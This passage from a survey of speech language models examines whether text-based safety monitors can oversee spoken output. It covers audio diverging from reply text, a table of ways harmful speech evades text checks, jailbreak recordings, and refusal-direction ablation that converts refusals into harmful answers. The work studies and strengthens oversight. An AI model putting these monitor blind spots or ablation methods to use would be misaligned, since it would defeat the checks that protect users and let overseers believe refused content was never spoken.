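Adding the text stream roughly tripled Moshi's accuracy on all three sets and required only one extra token per frame. Without it, Moshi seems unable to use much of the knowledge in Helium. Even with the text, Moshi scores well below Helium on TriviaQA. Défossez and colleagues attribute this to long questions and unusual phrasing, such as "On the human body, a keloid is a type of what?", which were rare in Moshi's training conversations.

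Moshi also scored well above SpeechGPT and Spectron on the question sets they shared. But the models have different text backbones and training data, so the scores don't show that writing word by word is better than writing the whole reply first (chain-of-modality). When Feng and colleagues trained both designs on the same data, chain-of-modality was more accurate than generating text and speech in parallel.

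These results measure language quality and knowledge, not safety. If writing text gives a speech model better access to facts its text backbone learned, it might also give better access to refusals the backbone learned. Moshi can't be used to test this, because the team built it on Helium straight after pretraining, before any training to refuse. Moshi learned to refuse from spoken examples in the last stage of fine-tuning, and the paper's toxicity test didn't include a version of Moshi without text for comparison.

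Moshi also seems to have lost some of its earlier abilities as it learned to speak. On MMLU, a broad test of written knowledge, Helium scored 54.3 and the finished Moshi scored 49.7. The team had tried to prevent such losses by using plain text for half the batches in the first stage of training. When they left those batches out, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 22.8 to 18.3 per cent. A model built on a backbone that does refuse could lose some refusals in the same way, unless its developers also include refusal examples in the training.

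### PersonaPlex and FLM-Audio

Moshi's design has spread. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) tests two Japanese versions, J-Moshi and LLM-jp-Moshi, along with versions that received further training by reinforcement learning.

PersonaPlex, from NVIDIA, starts from Moshi's weights and keeps its three kinds of input: the user's audio, the model's text and the model's audio. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (*PersonaPlex*, 2026) wanted it to take on different roles and voices. Before the conversation starts, their program plays a voice sample into the model's audio stream. It then forces a written description of the role into the model's text stream while the model's audio stream stays silent. Meanwhile, a steady 440 Hz tone fills the user's audio stream.

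The method worked well for customer service. Roy and colleagues scored answers with a judge model, and PersonaPlex averaged 4.48, compared with 1.75 for Moshi and 4.73 for Gemini. On requests the company couldn't meet, such as starting insurance cover the same afternoon when enrolment takes 48 hours, PersonaPlex scored 4.5 and Moshi 2.0.

Written instructions in the text stream can change what a Moshi-style model says aloud, including when it refuses a request. A developer could put safety rules in the same place. It's unclear whether the model would follow them under pressure, because the benchmark covers rude customers and impossible requests but not dangerous requests. PersonaPlex still doesn't transcribe what the user says.

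FLM-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model for English and Chinese, aligns text with speech by sentence instead of by word. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLM-Audio*, object to Moshi's padding because word-by-word alignment needs accurate timestamps for every word in the training data, and because breaking up sentences with padding makes the text unlike what the backbone has learned from. Their model writes each sentence without gaps, starting about two frames before the sound, then fills the text stream with wait tokens until the speech catches up.

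In the refusal above, FLM-Audio could write all seven text tokens in frames 1 to 7. If the speech ran from frame 3 to frame 15 as before, the whole refusal would be written by the time the user had heard "Sorry". The text gets further ahead of the speech in longer sentences. A ten-second sentence contains about 35 tokens, which take 2.8 seconds to write, so a monitor could read the end of it about seven seconds before the user heard it.

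This is much better for a safety check, and the response is as fast as Moshi's. However, the text may contain words the user never hears. FLM-Audio learns to stop both streams when the user interrupts, but by then it may have written most of a sentence and spoken only the beginning. Anyone using the text as a record would also need to know where the speech stopped.

Yao and colleagues compared the two alignments on a small scale, using 5 per cent of their data. With unbroken sentences, the recognition error rate was 18.2 per cent, against 22.3 per cent with a Moshi-like arrangement. Accuracy on a test of common sense was 61.6 per cent, against 58.3 per cent. The results support their argument, though a single pass over so little data can't show whether the gap would persist in a fully trained model.

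FLM-Audio does transcribe the user's request in the first stage of fine-tuning, before it writes and speaks a reply. The second stage removes the transcript, so the model answers directly from the audio. A version that skipped the first stage scored 4.59 out of 10 for following instructions, compared with 6.58 for the fully trained model. Practice at transcription seems to help even after the model stops writing transcripts, as in Yuen and colleagues' work on AnyGPT. But like Moshi, the finished model produces no transcript of the request for a monitor to read.

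### Reasoning in the empty frames

While the user is talking, Moshi's text stream is almost all PAD. A five-second question leaves about 62 places empty. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Moshi to use this space. Their version writes a transcript of the user's speech, then its reasoning, then the text of its reply, all in the same stream. Special markers surround the reasoning. The transcript runs 480 milliseconds behind the user.

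They tested it on spoken versions of five sets of reasoning questions, transcribing the model's speech and having a judge model check the answers. Average accuracy was 21.4 per cent for the original Moshi and 53.3 per cent for the new version. With the reasoning but no user transcript, it was 41.7 per cent, so the transcript accounted for nearly 12 points of the gain. On a sixth set, of simple factual questions, the transcript made little difference (57.8 per cent with it and 59.9 without it).

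These results make Moshi's missing transcript look like a bigger drawback than it did in 2024. They also suggest that a transcript might help a model refuse disguised harmful requests, which may take some working out. Plainly harmful requests may be easy to recognise, like the factual questions. The point about refusals is a guess, because the experiment contained no harmful requests.

Reasoning after the question ends keeps the user waiting, so Shih and colleagues taught the model to start sooner. They needed a way to tell when it has heard enough. For a question of N words, let Xₚ be the probability that a separate language model gives to the correct reasoning and answer after only the first p words. Their measure of completeness is

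ζ(p) = 1 − D(X_N ‖ Xₚ) / D(X_N ‖ X₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 0 before the question begins and 1 at the end. In "What is the capital of France, is it New York or Paris?", the model can start after "France". The team moved the reasoning in each training example to the point where ζ passed a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. The transcript and reasoning then take turns in the text stream, with markers at each switch.

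Starting to reason before the user finishes is riskier if the last words change the meaning. In *RetroThinker*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Moshi to check its own reasoning. The model marks each step as right or wrong after writing it, and corrects a wrong step before continuing. In one example, the model hears "The rug is 5 feet wider" and writes that the rug is 5 feet wide. The user continues "than the chair", and later says that the chair is 3 feet wide. The model marks its first step as wrong and writes that the rug is 8 feet wide.

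On spoken arithmetic problems, self-checking raised accuracy by 11 percentage points over a version that reasoned without checking, with about the same delay. The researchers scored the audio instead of the internal text because the audio is what the user hears. However, most of the speed that distinguished Moshi was gone. The self-checking versions that started early took 6.6 to 10 seconds to begin answering before a final round of training shortened their reasoning.

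The text stream of such a model includes reasoning that the model never speaks, some of which it has already rejected, so a monitor can't assume that all the text will be said aloud. The right-or-wrong markers are also unreliable, since in 42 per cent of the revisions the new step meant the same as the one it replaced.

*Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that writes text both while listening and while replying, and shows it to the user. *The Silent Thought* (2026) instead describes a full-duplex model that reasons in the network's internal states, so a monitor has no words of reasoning to read.

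## Whether the audio has to follow the text

A program that reads a speech model's reply text protects the user only if the speech has the same meaning. Models that write reply text usually produce it before the matching sound, but that order doesn't guarantee that the sound will follow the text.

### What each audio token depends on

Take a model like Moshi, which works in short time steps. In step s, let Wₛ be the new reply-text token, Aₛ the model's new audio tokens, and Uₛ the user's audio. Let Hₛ stand for everything that came before:

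Hₛ = (W₁ … Wₛ₋₁, A₁ … Aₛ₋₁, U₁ … Uₛ₋₁)

Given the user's audio, the joint probability of the reply text and the spoken reply is

P(W, A | U) = ∏ₛ P(Wₛ | Hₛ) · P(Aₛ | Wₛ, Hₛ)

where ∏ₛ means multiplying over all the steps. The last factor contains the new text token Wₛ, so the text can guide the sound. But it also contains Hₛ, which includes the user's voice and the sounds the model has already made. The same is true of chain-of-modality, where the recording stays in the context while the model speaks.

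The audio has to follow the text only if P(Aₛ | Wₛ, Hₛ) is zero for every sound that doesn't fit the text. The network doesn't guarantee this, because its final layer gives every audio token a nonzero probability. Training makes mismatched sounds unlikely, since the text and recordings in the training data mostly match and the text is a strong predictor of the next sound. However, Moshi's loss compares the model's text and speech with their own targets, not with each other. Some of those targets probably disagree too, because Whisper transcribed Moshi's recordings and makes mistakes.

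The model therefore has to learn to make its speech match the text, and small error rates add up. If each spoken word independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of matching the text, a 100-word reply would still have about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one wrong word.

A cascade's synthesiser has a simpler formula:

P(A | W) = ∏ₛ P(Aₛ | W, A₁ … Aₛ₋₁)

*Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model reasons, a second rewrites the reasoning as speakable sentences, and an off-the-shelf synthesiser reads those sentences aloud. The synthesiser receives only the sentences, not the user's audio, so it may skip or garble a word but can't answer the user's question by itself. In an end-to-end model, the network that produces the sound can draw on the question as well as the text.

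Designers often deliberately give the speech part of a model more than text. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (Gong, 2026) gives the example of a Mandarin character pronounced *de* or *di* depending on the context. MiniMind-O's speech module therefore also reads an internal state from the middle of the language model, along with its own earlier audio. The model is very small, with about 0.1 billion parameters, and a recogniser's transcript of its speech differs from its text in roughly 9 per cent of characters. When speaking longer English replies, it tends to leave words out.

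### When other inputs disturb the speech

An experiment at Microsoft shows how far the speech can diverge from the text while the text stays intact. In *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) added a speech module to a model that already understood speech and answered in text. They froze the original model, so training the speech module could not change the text. At each step, the speech module of their system, PRIME-Speech, receives an internal state from about two-thirds of the way through the text network, the previous text token, and a summary of its latest audio. It doesn't receive the text token the model is generating at that step.

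The team tested this system on 28 conversations totalling 179 turns. Normally, the program clears the speech module's memory of old audio at the start of each turn. With this clearing, the text and speech differed by less than 4 per cent of words throughout the conversation. When the program kept the old audio, the difference was 5.6 per cent on the second turn, 66 per cent on the third and 130 per cent on the fourth. (The difference can exceed 100 per cent because extra words count as errors.) From the fifth turn on, none of the spoken answers were correct.

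The text model kept its full memory of the conversation in both versions, and it never read the audio memory that caused the failure. Someone monitoring only the text would have had no sign that the speech had broken down. But this breakdown doesn't show that the speech module would give a fluent answer that differed from the text.

The user's voice can also disturb a reply. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, built two full-duplex models from the same parts. One adds the user's audio to the model's own text and audio at every step, as Moshi does, while the other keeps the user's audio in a separate memory that the language model can access. When the first model failed to stop for an interruption, it often became incoherent and seemed to blend the user's words into its reply. In the same situation, the second usually continued its original answer.

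The separation lowered performance. On one set of spoken questions, the second model's speech scored 38.3, compared with 50.7 for the first model's. The interruption finding comes from a review of failed cases, in which the text may have gone wrong along with the speech. It shows that the user's audio can affect a reply in progress, but not that the speech departed from the text.

A design can tie the text and audio together more tightly. *Stream-Omni* (2025) describes a model that writes a text token, generates sound until its own recognition layer detects a new token in that sound, and only then writes the next text token. This keeps the speech in pace with the text, but the check is only as reliable as the recognition layer.

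### Speaking with the text missing

Moshi's training gives some idea of how much its speech depends on the text. During pre-training, Défossez and colleagues masked the text tokens accompanying the audio with a probability of 30 per cent. They also varied the delay between text and audio. As a result, the text was often missing or late, and the network had to predict the next sound from the earlier audio and whatever text it had.

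Moshi was therefore often trained to produce speech without being given the words. Its audio could depart from the text, because the network has learned other ways to choose its next sound. But Moshi may still rely heavily on text when it is available, since masking trains the model to handle missing text, not text that conflicts with the audio.

The later stages of training also fixed the delay at zero, so Moshi was trained on aligned text and sound. Moshi's speech-synthesis version came from the same pre-training and still followed a supplied script fairly closely. But ordinary training never deliberately paired a refusal in text with compliance in sound, so it gives no direct evidence of which one Moshi would follow if they conflicted.

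The timing of the text matters in other designs too. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TurnGuide*, trained a full-duplex model to write a few words of text shortly before speaking them. They then trained versions with the text four seconds too early or too late. On a ten-point scale, a judge model's average score for the coherence of the conversation fell from 6.76 to 5.61 with early text and to 5.94 with late text. Late text can arrive after the speech it was supposed to guide. The scores measure conversation quality, so they are only indirect evidence about whether the speech matches the text.

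### Three points of failure

Suppose a user asks aloud, "How do I get into a stranger's car?" A harmful answer could get past the text in three ways, and each kind of text helps with different ones:

| What goes wrong | Check on the user transcript | Check on the reply text |
|---|---|---|
| The user transcript is wrong. It reads "How do I get into a car?" | Misses the problem, because the written request looks harmless | Catches it only if the reply text is harmful |
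| The reply text is harmful. It explains how to break in. | Can prevent it by blocking the request | Catches it, if the check recognises the harm |
| The audio departs from the reply text. The text refuses and the speech explains how to break in. | Helps only if it has already blocked the request | Misses it |

Moshi doesn't transcribe the user's speech, so the only text its developers have is the text of its replies. They tested Moshi for toxic output using that text alone. This test can detect harmful text in a reply, but not speech that departs from harmless text.

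To catch such a departure, a developer has to check the audio itself, for example by transcribing it with a speech recogniser and running a safety filter on the transcript. If the program plays the speech immediately, the check comes too late for the words it has already played. Waiting for the check to finish before playing the speech brings back some of the delay that end-to-end models were supposed to remove.

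### How well speech and text agree in ordinary use

The usual measure is the word error rate. A recogniser transcribes the speech, and a program counts the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I needed to turn the reference text into that transcript. If the reference has N words, the rate is (S + D + I) / N.

Moshi's synthesis version had a word error rate of 4.7 per cent, or roughly one error in every 21 words, on read sentences lasting four to ten seconds. VALL-E, a dedicated synthesiser, scored 5.9 per cent, and NaturalSpeech 3 scored 1.81 per cent. These figures show that Moshi's design can follow a script when the text runs ahead of the audio, but they don't measure how closely the conversational Moshi follows its own text.

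Compressing Moshi, by storing its weights in fewer bits, can damage the sound. Défossez and colleagues checked about five seconds of output at a time for faults, using patterns in how predictable the tokens were. They found no faults in 95.8 per cent of the uncompressed model's output, 95.7 per cent with the better 4-bit version, and 80.7 per cent with the 3-bit version of the same format. At 2 bits, 45.4 per cent had no faults, 40.9 per cent was noisy and 12.7 per cent was gibberish. The researchers didn't compare the text with the speech, and compression affects both, so these faults don't measure how often the two disagree. But given these faults, a developer who tests agreement on the full model should test it again after compressing it.

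Other researchers have compared models' reply text directly with transcripts of their speech. The table below combines three studies. The first two columns of results come from Hu and colleagues, who counted wrong words in tests on spoken questions and multi-turn conversations. *VocalBench-zh* (2025) counted wrong phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, in replies to Mandarin requests. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted characters in Chinese and words in English. It reports agreement rather than errors, so the last column shows 100 minus its figures.

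| Model | Spoken questions | Conversations | Mandarin requests | Chinese and English tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 21.5% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 14.9% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 2.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 14.9% | 10.9% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 8.6% | 6.2% | 33.9% | 5.7% |
| MiMo-Audio-Instruct | Not tested | Not tested | 2.8% | 68.4% |

The columns use different units, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the models' rankings change greatly from one column to another. Qwen2.5-Omni has the worst result on spoken questions and the best in every other column. MiMo-Audio-Instruct does fairly well in one study and very badly in another. Agreement seems to depend heavily on the language, the kind of reply and the settings, so a developer can't assume that a figure from one test holds for a different product.

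In the best end-to-end models, the speech matches the text about as closely as it does in a cascade. In *VocalBench-zh*, the cascade had an error rate of 0.8 per cent, and Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio had about the same. Higher error rates in other models came mostly from repeated phrases, missing fragments and speech that cut off early. These results don't suggest that models often write one answer and fluently speak another.

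But disagreement can make a safety score misleading. Of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested, MiMo-Audio-Instruct had the highest score for safety and morality (99.36 per cent) but the lowest agreement between text and speech (31.61 per cent). The safety score came from the text, so it is weak evidence of what a user would have heard. The model's sound quality was also the lowest of the group, and much of its speech may simply have been garbled.

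### The missing "not"

Word error rate treats every word as equally important. Suppose a model writes this 25-word reply:

"You should not take these two medicines together. Wait six hours between them, drink plenty of water, and call a pharmacist if you feel dizzy."

If the speech leaves out "not", the advice becomes dangerous, but the word error rate is one error in 25 words, or 4 per cent, lower than the rate for Moshi's synthesis version. If the speech instead says "shouldn't" for "should not", the meaning is the same, but the program counts one substitution and one deletion, which doubles the rate to 8 per cent.

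Averages also hide rare failures. If the speech in one reply out of a thousand differed completely from the text, with a word error rate of 100 per cent, the average over replies of similar length would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. To find these failures, researchers need to compare the meaning of the text and audio in each reply and report how many replies differ. Refusals need particular care, since "I can help" and "I can't help" may differ by a single faint consonant.

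### Recognisers make mistakes too

The recogniser that checks the speech also gets words wrong. Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used Whisper-large-v3 for English. Lu and colleagues list its word error rate as 2.01 per cent on a standard set of clear recordings and 3.91 per cent on a harder set. If a speech model's audio and text appear to differ by 2 per cent, the recogniser's errors could account for the whole difference.

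A recogniser can also be inconsistent. *GSLM2* (2026) describes a test with pairs of spoken stories that share their first four sentences but end differently. Whisper sometimes transcribed the shared sentences differently in the two recordings. Notation also creates false differences when the text has "8:45" and the transcript has "eight forty-five". Li and colleagues standardise the text and the transcript before comparing them, but still warn that recognition errors can contribute to the gap.

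Ordinary synthesisers provide a baseline, since they receive the exact words and have no other source for what to say. In *Fanar 2.0* (2026), three Arabic synthesisers had word error rates between 1.42 and 1.55 per cent. The best English result in *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), on the harder task of acting out scenes with several speakers, was 3.97 per cent. These rates include both the synthesiser's mistakes and the speech recogniser's. A speech model with a similar rate on the same material may be following its text about as well as a synthesiser does.

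The recogniser can cause a false safety alarm by missing a "not" that the user heard clearly. It can also hide a real problem by writing the word that would normally fit when the speech was slurred or wrong.

If real splits are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose that 100 replies in 100,000 change meaning in speech, and that the recogniser catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 1,099 replies, of which only about 9 per cent would be real splits. A second recogniser could remove some of the false alarms, but somebody would still have to listen to the recording when words are short or unclear.

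## Interpretability experiments on hidden transcription and refusal

Comparing reply text with speech examines only text the model has written. A model that doesn't write a transcript of the user's speech may still form one in its internal states. If that hidden transcript were enough to trigger the refusals learned from text, the main benefit of writing it out would be that a monitor could read it. Researchers have looked for hidden transcripts and for hidden signs of refusal, mostly in separate experiments.

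### Ways to examine internal states

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes its input through a stack of layers, often about 30. After each layer, every position in the input has a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. Normally the model makes its prediction from only the final layer's hidden state, which it multiplies by a table of weights to get a score for every token.

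The logit lens applies this conversion early. For a hidden state h from a middle layer, it computes

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

where W is the model's own output table, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that this is an approximation. A word that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the last layer, and information the model relies on may never rank highly.

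A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. To detect harmful requests, they collect hidden states h from harmful and harmless examples and fit weights w and b so that w·h + b is high for the harmful ones. A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. But a probe can score well by relying on information that the model doesn't use.

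Concept erasure tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers find the directions in the hidden states that predict a concept, remove them, and let the model continue. If performance falls much further than it does after removing random directions, the model probably depended on something in the concept directions.

### Speech models that behave like cascades

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, starts from a simple prediction. If the transcript contains everything a task requires, a speech model should give the same answers as a cascade, including the same wrong answers. The condition is

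I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

where A is the recording, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. It means that someone who has the transcript learns almost nothing more about the answer from the recording.

For a fair comparison, Billa paired Whisper with the same language model used inside each open speech model: Llama 3.1 for Ultravox, Qwen2 for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. Otherwise, two systems might disagree because one reasons better, not because they process audio differently. These speech models all answer in text. The tasks included sorting news by topic, judging sentiment and answering common-sense questions, but none tested safety.

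Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On news topics, Ultravox and its matched cascade agreed with a kappa of 0.93. With four equally common topics, they would give the same answer about 95 per cent of the time. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong topic in 96 per cent of cases, usually despite a correct transcription. Ultravox's kappa was 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. Qwen2-Audio's ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 across the three tasks, so it behaved less like its cascade.

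The logit lens revealed transcript words inside both models. At Ultravox's last layer, 34 per cent of the decoded tokens appeared in the correct transcript. In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23 per cent a few layers earlier, with fragments in several languages.

Billa then gave Ultravox's decoded text to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 and compared its answers with Ultravox's own. Agreement (kappa) was 0.94 on news topics, so even this rough text was enough for that task, but it was only 0.14 on sentiment and 0.25 on common-sense questions. A few keywords can identify a story about football, but sentiment can depend on a single word. Hidden text this rough could also lose the words that make a request harmful.

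To test whether the models depend on their hidden text, Billa erased parts of the hidden states at nine layers. The table shows accuracy afterwards:

| What was erased | Ultravox, topics | Ultravox, sentiment | Qwen2-Audio, topics | Qwen2-Audio, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| Directions that predict the first word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Directions that predict characters in order | 9.0% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
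| The same number of random directions as for the first word | 78.9% | 84.6% | 74.0% | 79.5% |

Billa concludes that both models need text representations to do these tasks. The contrast with random directions supports this, but the scores of zero are suspiciously low. Guessing between two sentiments would score about 50 per cent, so a model that scores zero has probably stopped giving usable answers. The erasure also continued while the models wrote their answers, so it may have damaged both their ability to write and any hidden transcript.

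A hidden transcript may also be less accurate than a good recogniser's. When Billa mixed in babble as loud as the speech, the cascade using Whisper and Qwen2.5 lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points across the three tasks. The speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and common-sense questions. On sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of that cascade to 5.6 points behind it.

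*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Omni beat a roughly matched cascade at every noise level, and its lead was larger in severe noise. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples of errors by both types of system. In one command, the recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", which misled the cascade, while the speech model could often recover the intended meaning from the sound. In another, the speech model replaced "rap" with "rock". Which system works better in noise seems to depend on the model, the language and the task.

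### Hidden words in models that produce speech

Billa's models wrote text answers, which makes their internal text less surprising. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* examines models that continue speech with more speech. Sentences in their training data have some words as text and others as audio tokens. The models are trained only to predict the next token, never to transcribe a recording.

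In a 3-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.2, the logit lens gave mostly audio tokens up to layer 2, mostly text tokens from layer 2 to layer 25, and audio tokens again from layer 26 to the output. When the input was written text, the predictions were text throughout.

The researchers then checked whether the hidden text matched the spoken words, using 282 short prompts such as "The capital of France is". They counted a word as recovered if it was among the top ten candidates at any layer and at any moment while the voice was saying it. The logit lens recovered about 62 per cent of words, comparing the hidden states with the model's own states for written words recovered 69 per cent, and linear probes recovered over 80 per cent. This criterion is generous, but other words of similar frequency scored much lower. On natural recordings, the three methods recovered 72, 40 and 89 per cent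 respectively.

The hidden transcription depends on training. In one set of training runs, the logit lens recovered 49 per cent of words from a model that started as a text model and trained on mixed sentences. The figure fell to 4 per cent without the mixed sentences and to 2 per cent without the text model's starting weights. Developers therefore can't assume that every speech model contains a usable transcript.

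Some of the hidden words are wrong. The logit lens decoded "lime" as "line", and gave "pack" before "Pakistan". The researchers warn that finding a word in the hidden states doesn't show that the model uses it. Models with better hidden transcription tended to know more facts (a rank correlation of 0.70), but some other difference between the models could explain this.

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex while the user was talking and the model's text stream was mostly PAD. When the user asked "How does water treatment make tap water safe to drink in modern cities?", the lens decoded "water" from the middle layers around "tap" and "drink" around "to".

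These words are guesses about what the user will say next, more than a record of what they have said. That fits the training PersonaPlex inherited from Moshi, which included predicting the user's audio. The examples show that the model follows the user's wording without writing it down, but they don't measure how completely.

This hidden listening is weaker when the user interrupts. PersonaPlex took about 0.6 seconds to shift from predicting its own speech to predicting the user's. Chang and colleagues tested the effect with questions whose first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" PersonaPlex named the subject in 74 per cent of its answers when it had been silent beforehand, but in only 40 per cent when the question interrupted it. Adding a correction to the hidden states at the start of the interruption raised this to 72 per cent. A model could miss the most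 important word of a harmful request in the same way, although the test didn't include harmful requests.

### Risk information without refusal

Forming the right words internally does not guarantee that a model will refuse a harmful request. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether jailbreaks succeed because the model doesn't recognize the danger or because it recognizes the danger but fails to act on it. They studied six models that take in audio and answer in text, including Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox and Voxtral.

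They used harmful recordings that had led to unsafe answers and harmless recordings that had led to safe ones. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to separate the two groups using the hidden state of the last input token. They also applied the logit lens while each model generated its answer, and added up the probabilities of tokens that usually begin a refusal.

In Qwen2-Audio, the probe separated the groups increasingly well in the middle and late layers, but the refusal probability stayed near zero. The other five models showed a similar pattern. Liao and colleagues call this the risk-to-refusal gap.

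The refusal probability is low partly because the harmful recordings included only requests that the models had answered. The probe result is more informative, but it may overstate how much the model recognised. The harmful recordings came from jailbreak collections that include distorted audio and conversations between several speakers. If the harmless recordings were more ordinary, the probe could have separated the two groups partly by sound or format. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a related problem in text models, where probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

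Liao and colleagues also built a defence from the internal signal. A small network, the gate, reads a hidden state in a middle layer and produces a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough, extra trained weights A and B change the hidden state h in the later layers:

h ← h + α · g · B(A(h))

Here α sets the strength of the change, and the original model's weights stay fixed. The average rate of unsafe answers across the six models and three jailbreak collections fell from 17.9 to 0.4 per cent. When training excluded the test collection, the rate was 2.6 per cent.

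Refusals of harmless requests also rose, by an average of 6.3 percentage points. In Qwen2-Audio, they rose by 21.9 points with the extra weights on for every request, compared with 5.3 points with the gate. So the hidden states contain enough information to help decide when to refuse, even for unfamiliar jailbreaks. But the gate and the extra weights learned to use that information in new training, so their success doesn't show that the original model had detected the danger.

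When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal, the damage seems to happen inside the language model. Roh and colleagues kept the audio encoder fixed during fine-tuning, but the internal signal associated with refusal still weakened in the late layers. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests restored most of the lost safety, which suggests the model still had the ability to refuse.

The information may also be present in a form that the refusal training doesn't cover. According to *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026), inputs other than text move the hidden states away from the directions linked to refusal, and correcting this shift while the model runs restores its detection of harm. If so, a probe trained on audio could detect the risk even though the model's inherited refusal responds weakly to it.

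### Removing the refusal direction

Foo and Lee tested which internal information a refusal actually depends on. They turned 588 harmful requests into synthetic speech and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with one about how security teams contain it. At each layer they tested, the average hidden state for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones gave a direction, r. They then removed that direction from each hidden state x:

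x′ = x − (x · r) r

and rescaled the result to its original length. If a model needs r to refuse, this should make it more likely to comply.

They measured the effect on the first token of the answer. Let z be the model's score for a token. The refusal margin is

G = log Σ eᶻ (refusal openings) − log Σ eᶻ (compliant openings)

where the refusal openings include "I'm" and "Sorry", and the compliant ones include "Sure" and "Here".

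In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered G by 7.10, from 6.85 to −0.25. The combined probability of the refusal openings went from about 940 times that of the compliant ones to slightly below it. Removing the equivalent direction at the projector, where audio enters the language model, lowered G by only 0.013. The test requests came from types of harm that Foo and Lee had left out when calculating the directions.

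Setting the audio encoder's whole output to zero lowered G by 4.7, so the audio matters despite the projector result. The refusal may depend on a more complex pattern at the projector that removing a few directions doesn't disturb.

The layer 8 direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but removing it lowered G by only 0.10. Information that a researcher can read from a layer with a probe may therefore have very little influence on the answer. So the gap in AEGIS doesn't by itself show that a model "knew" a request was dangerous and answered anyway.

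The refusal also seems to come largely from the original text model. Foo and Lee calculated a direction from typed versions of the requests, then removed it while the model processed speech. This had 99 per cent of the effect of removing the direction calculated from audio. The model may be using an internal transcript to connect speech to refusal, but the experiment didn't test this.

The size of the main result depends on the harmless requests used for comparison. Foo and Lee generated their harmless requests from templates, so these requests differed from the harmful ones in style as well as content. With more natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, though it was still far larger than at layer 8. The experiments also used only synthetic voices.

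A change in the first token doesn't always produce a harmful answer:

| Model | Harmful requests refused before removal | Refusal margin before removal | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
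| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The change for Audio Flamingo 3 isn't directly comparable, because its direction came from the same requests that Foo and Lee tested it on. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with the highest margins, so they may still have leaned towards refusal after the direction was removed.

DeSTA2.5 receives a separate recogniser's transcript along with the audio, and none of its refusals became harmful answers. The transcript may not be the reason, because Ultravox, which is built on the same text model, Llama 3.1, lost only 10 per cent of its refusals without one.

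### What a written transcript could add

Qwen2.5-Omni refused every plainly harmful request in Foo and Lee's test without writing down what the user said. So some models don't need a written transcript to refuse some harmful requests.

Hidden text isn't sufficient for refusal either. Qwen2-Audio is the clearest case. Billa decoded transcript words from its hidden states, and Liao and colleagues decoded information about risk, yet the model gave unsafe answers to 42 per cent of the jailbreaks hidden in multi-speaker conversations. The two teams used different recordings, so they haven't shown that the model had the right words for a particular jailbreak when it complied. All six models in AEGIS also wrote their answers as text, so reply text didn't guarantee refusal.

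A written transcript could still help, because every later token depends on it. Suppose a spoken word first becomes recognisable as text at layer 20. The model can use that text only in the layers above. If the model writes the word as a token, that token is fed back into the model and passes through every layer from the first, including those that were most important for refusal.

This may matter in Ultravox. Almost no transcript words were visible with the logit lens before layer 20 of 32, the layer where Foo and Lee measured the largest effect on refusal. The hidden transcript may therefore form too late for the model to make full use of its inherited refusals. This is speculative because the two studies used different versions of Ultravox, and the words may exist earlier in a form that the logit lens can't decode. The argument would also be weaker for the interleaved models, where text-like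 states begin at layer 2.

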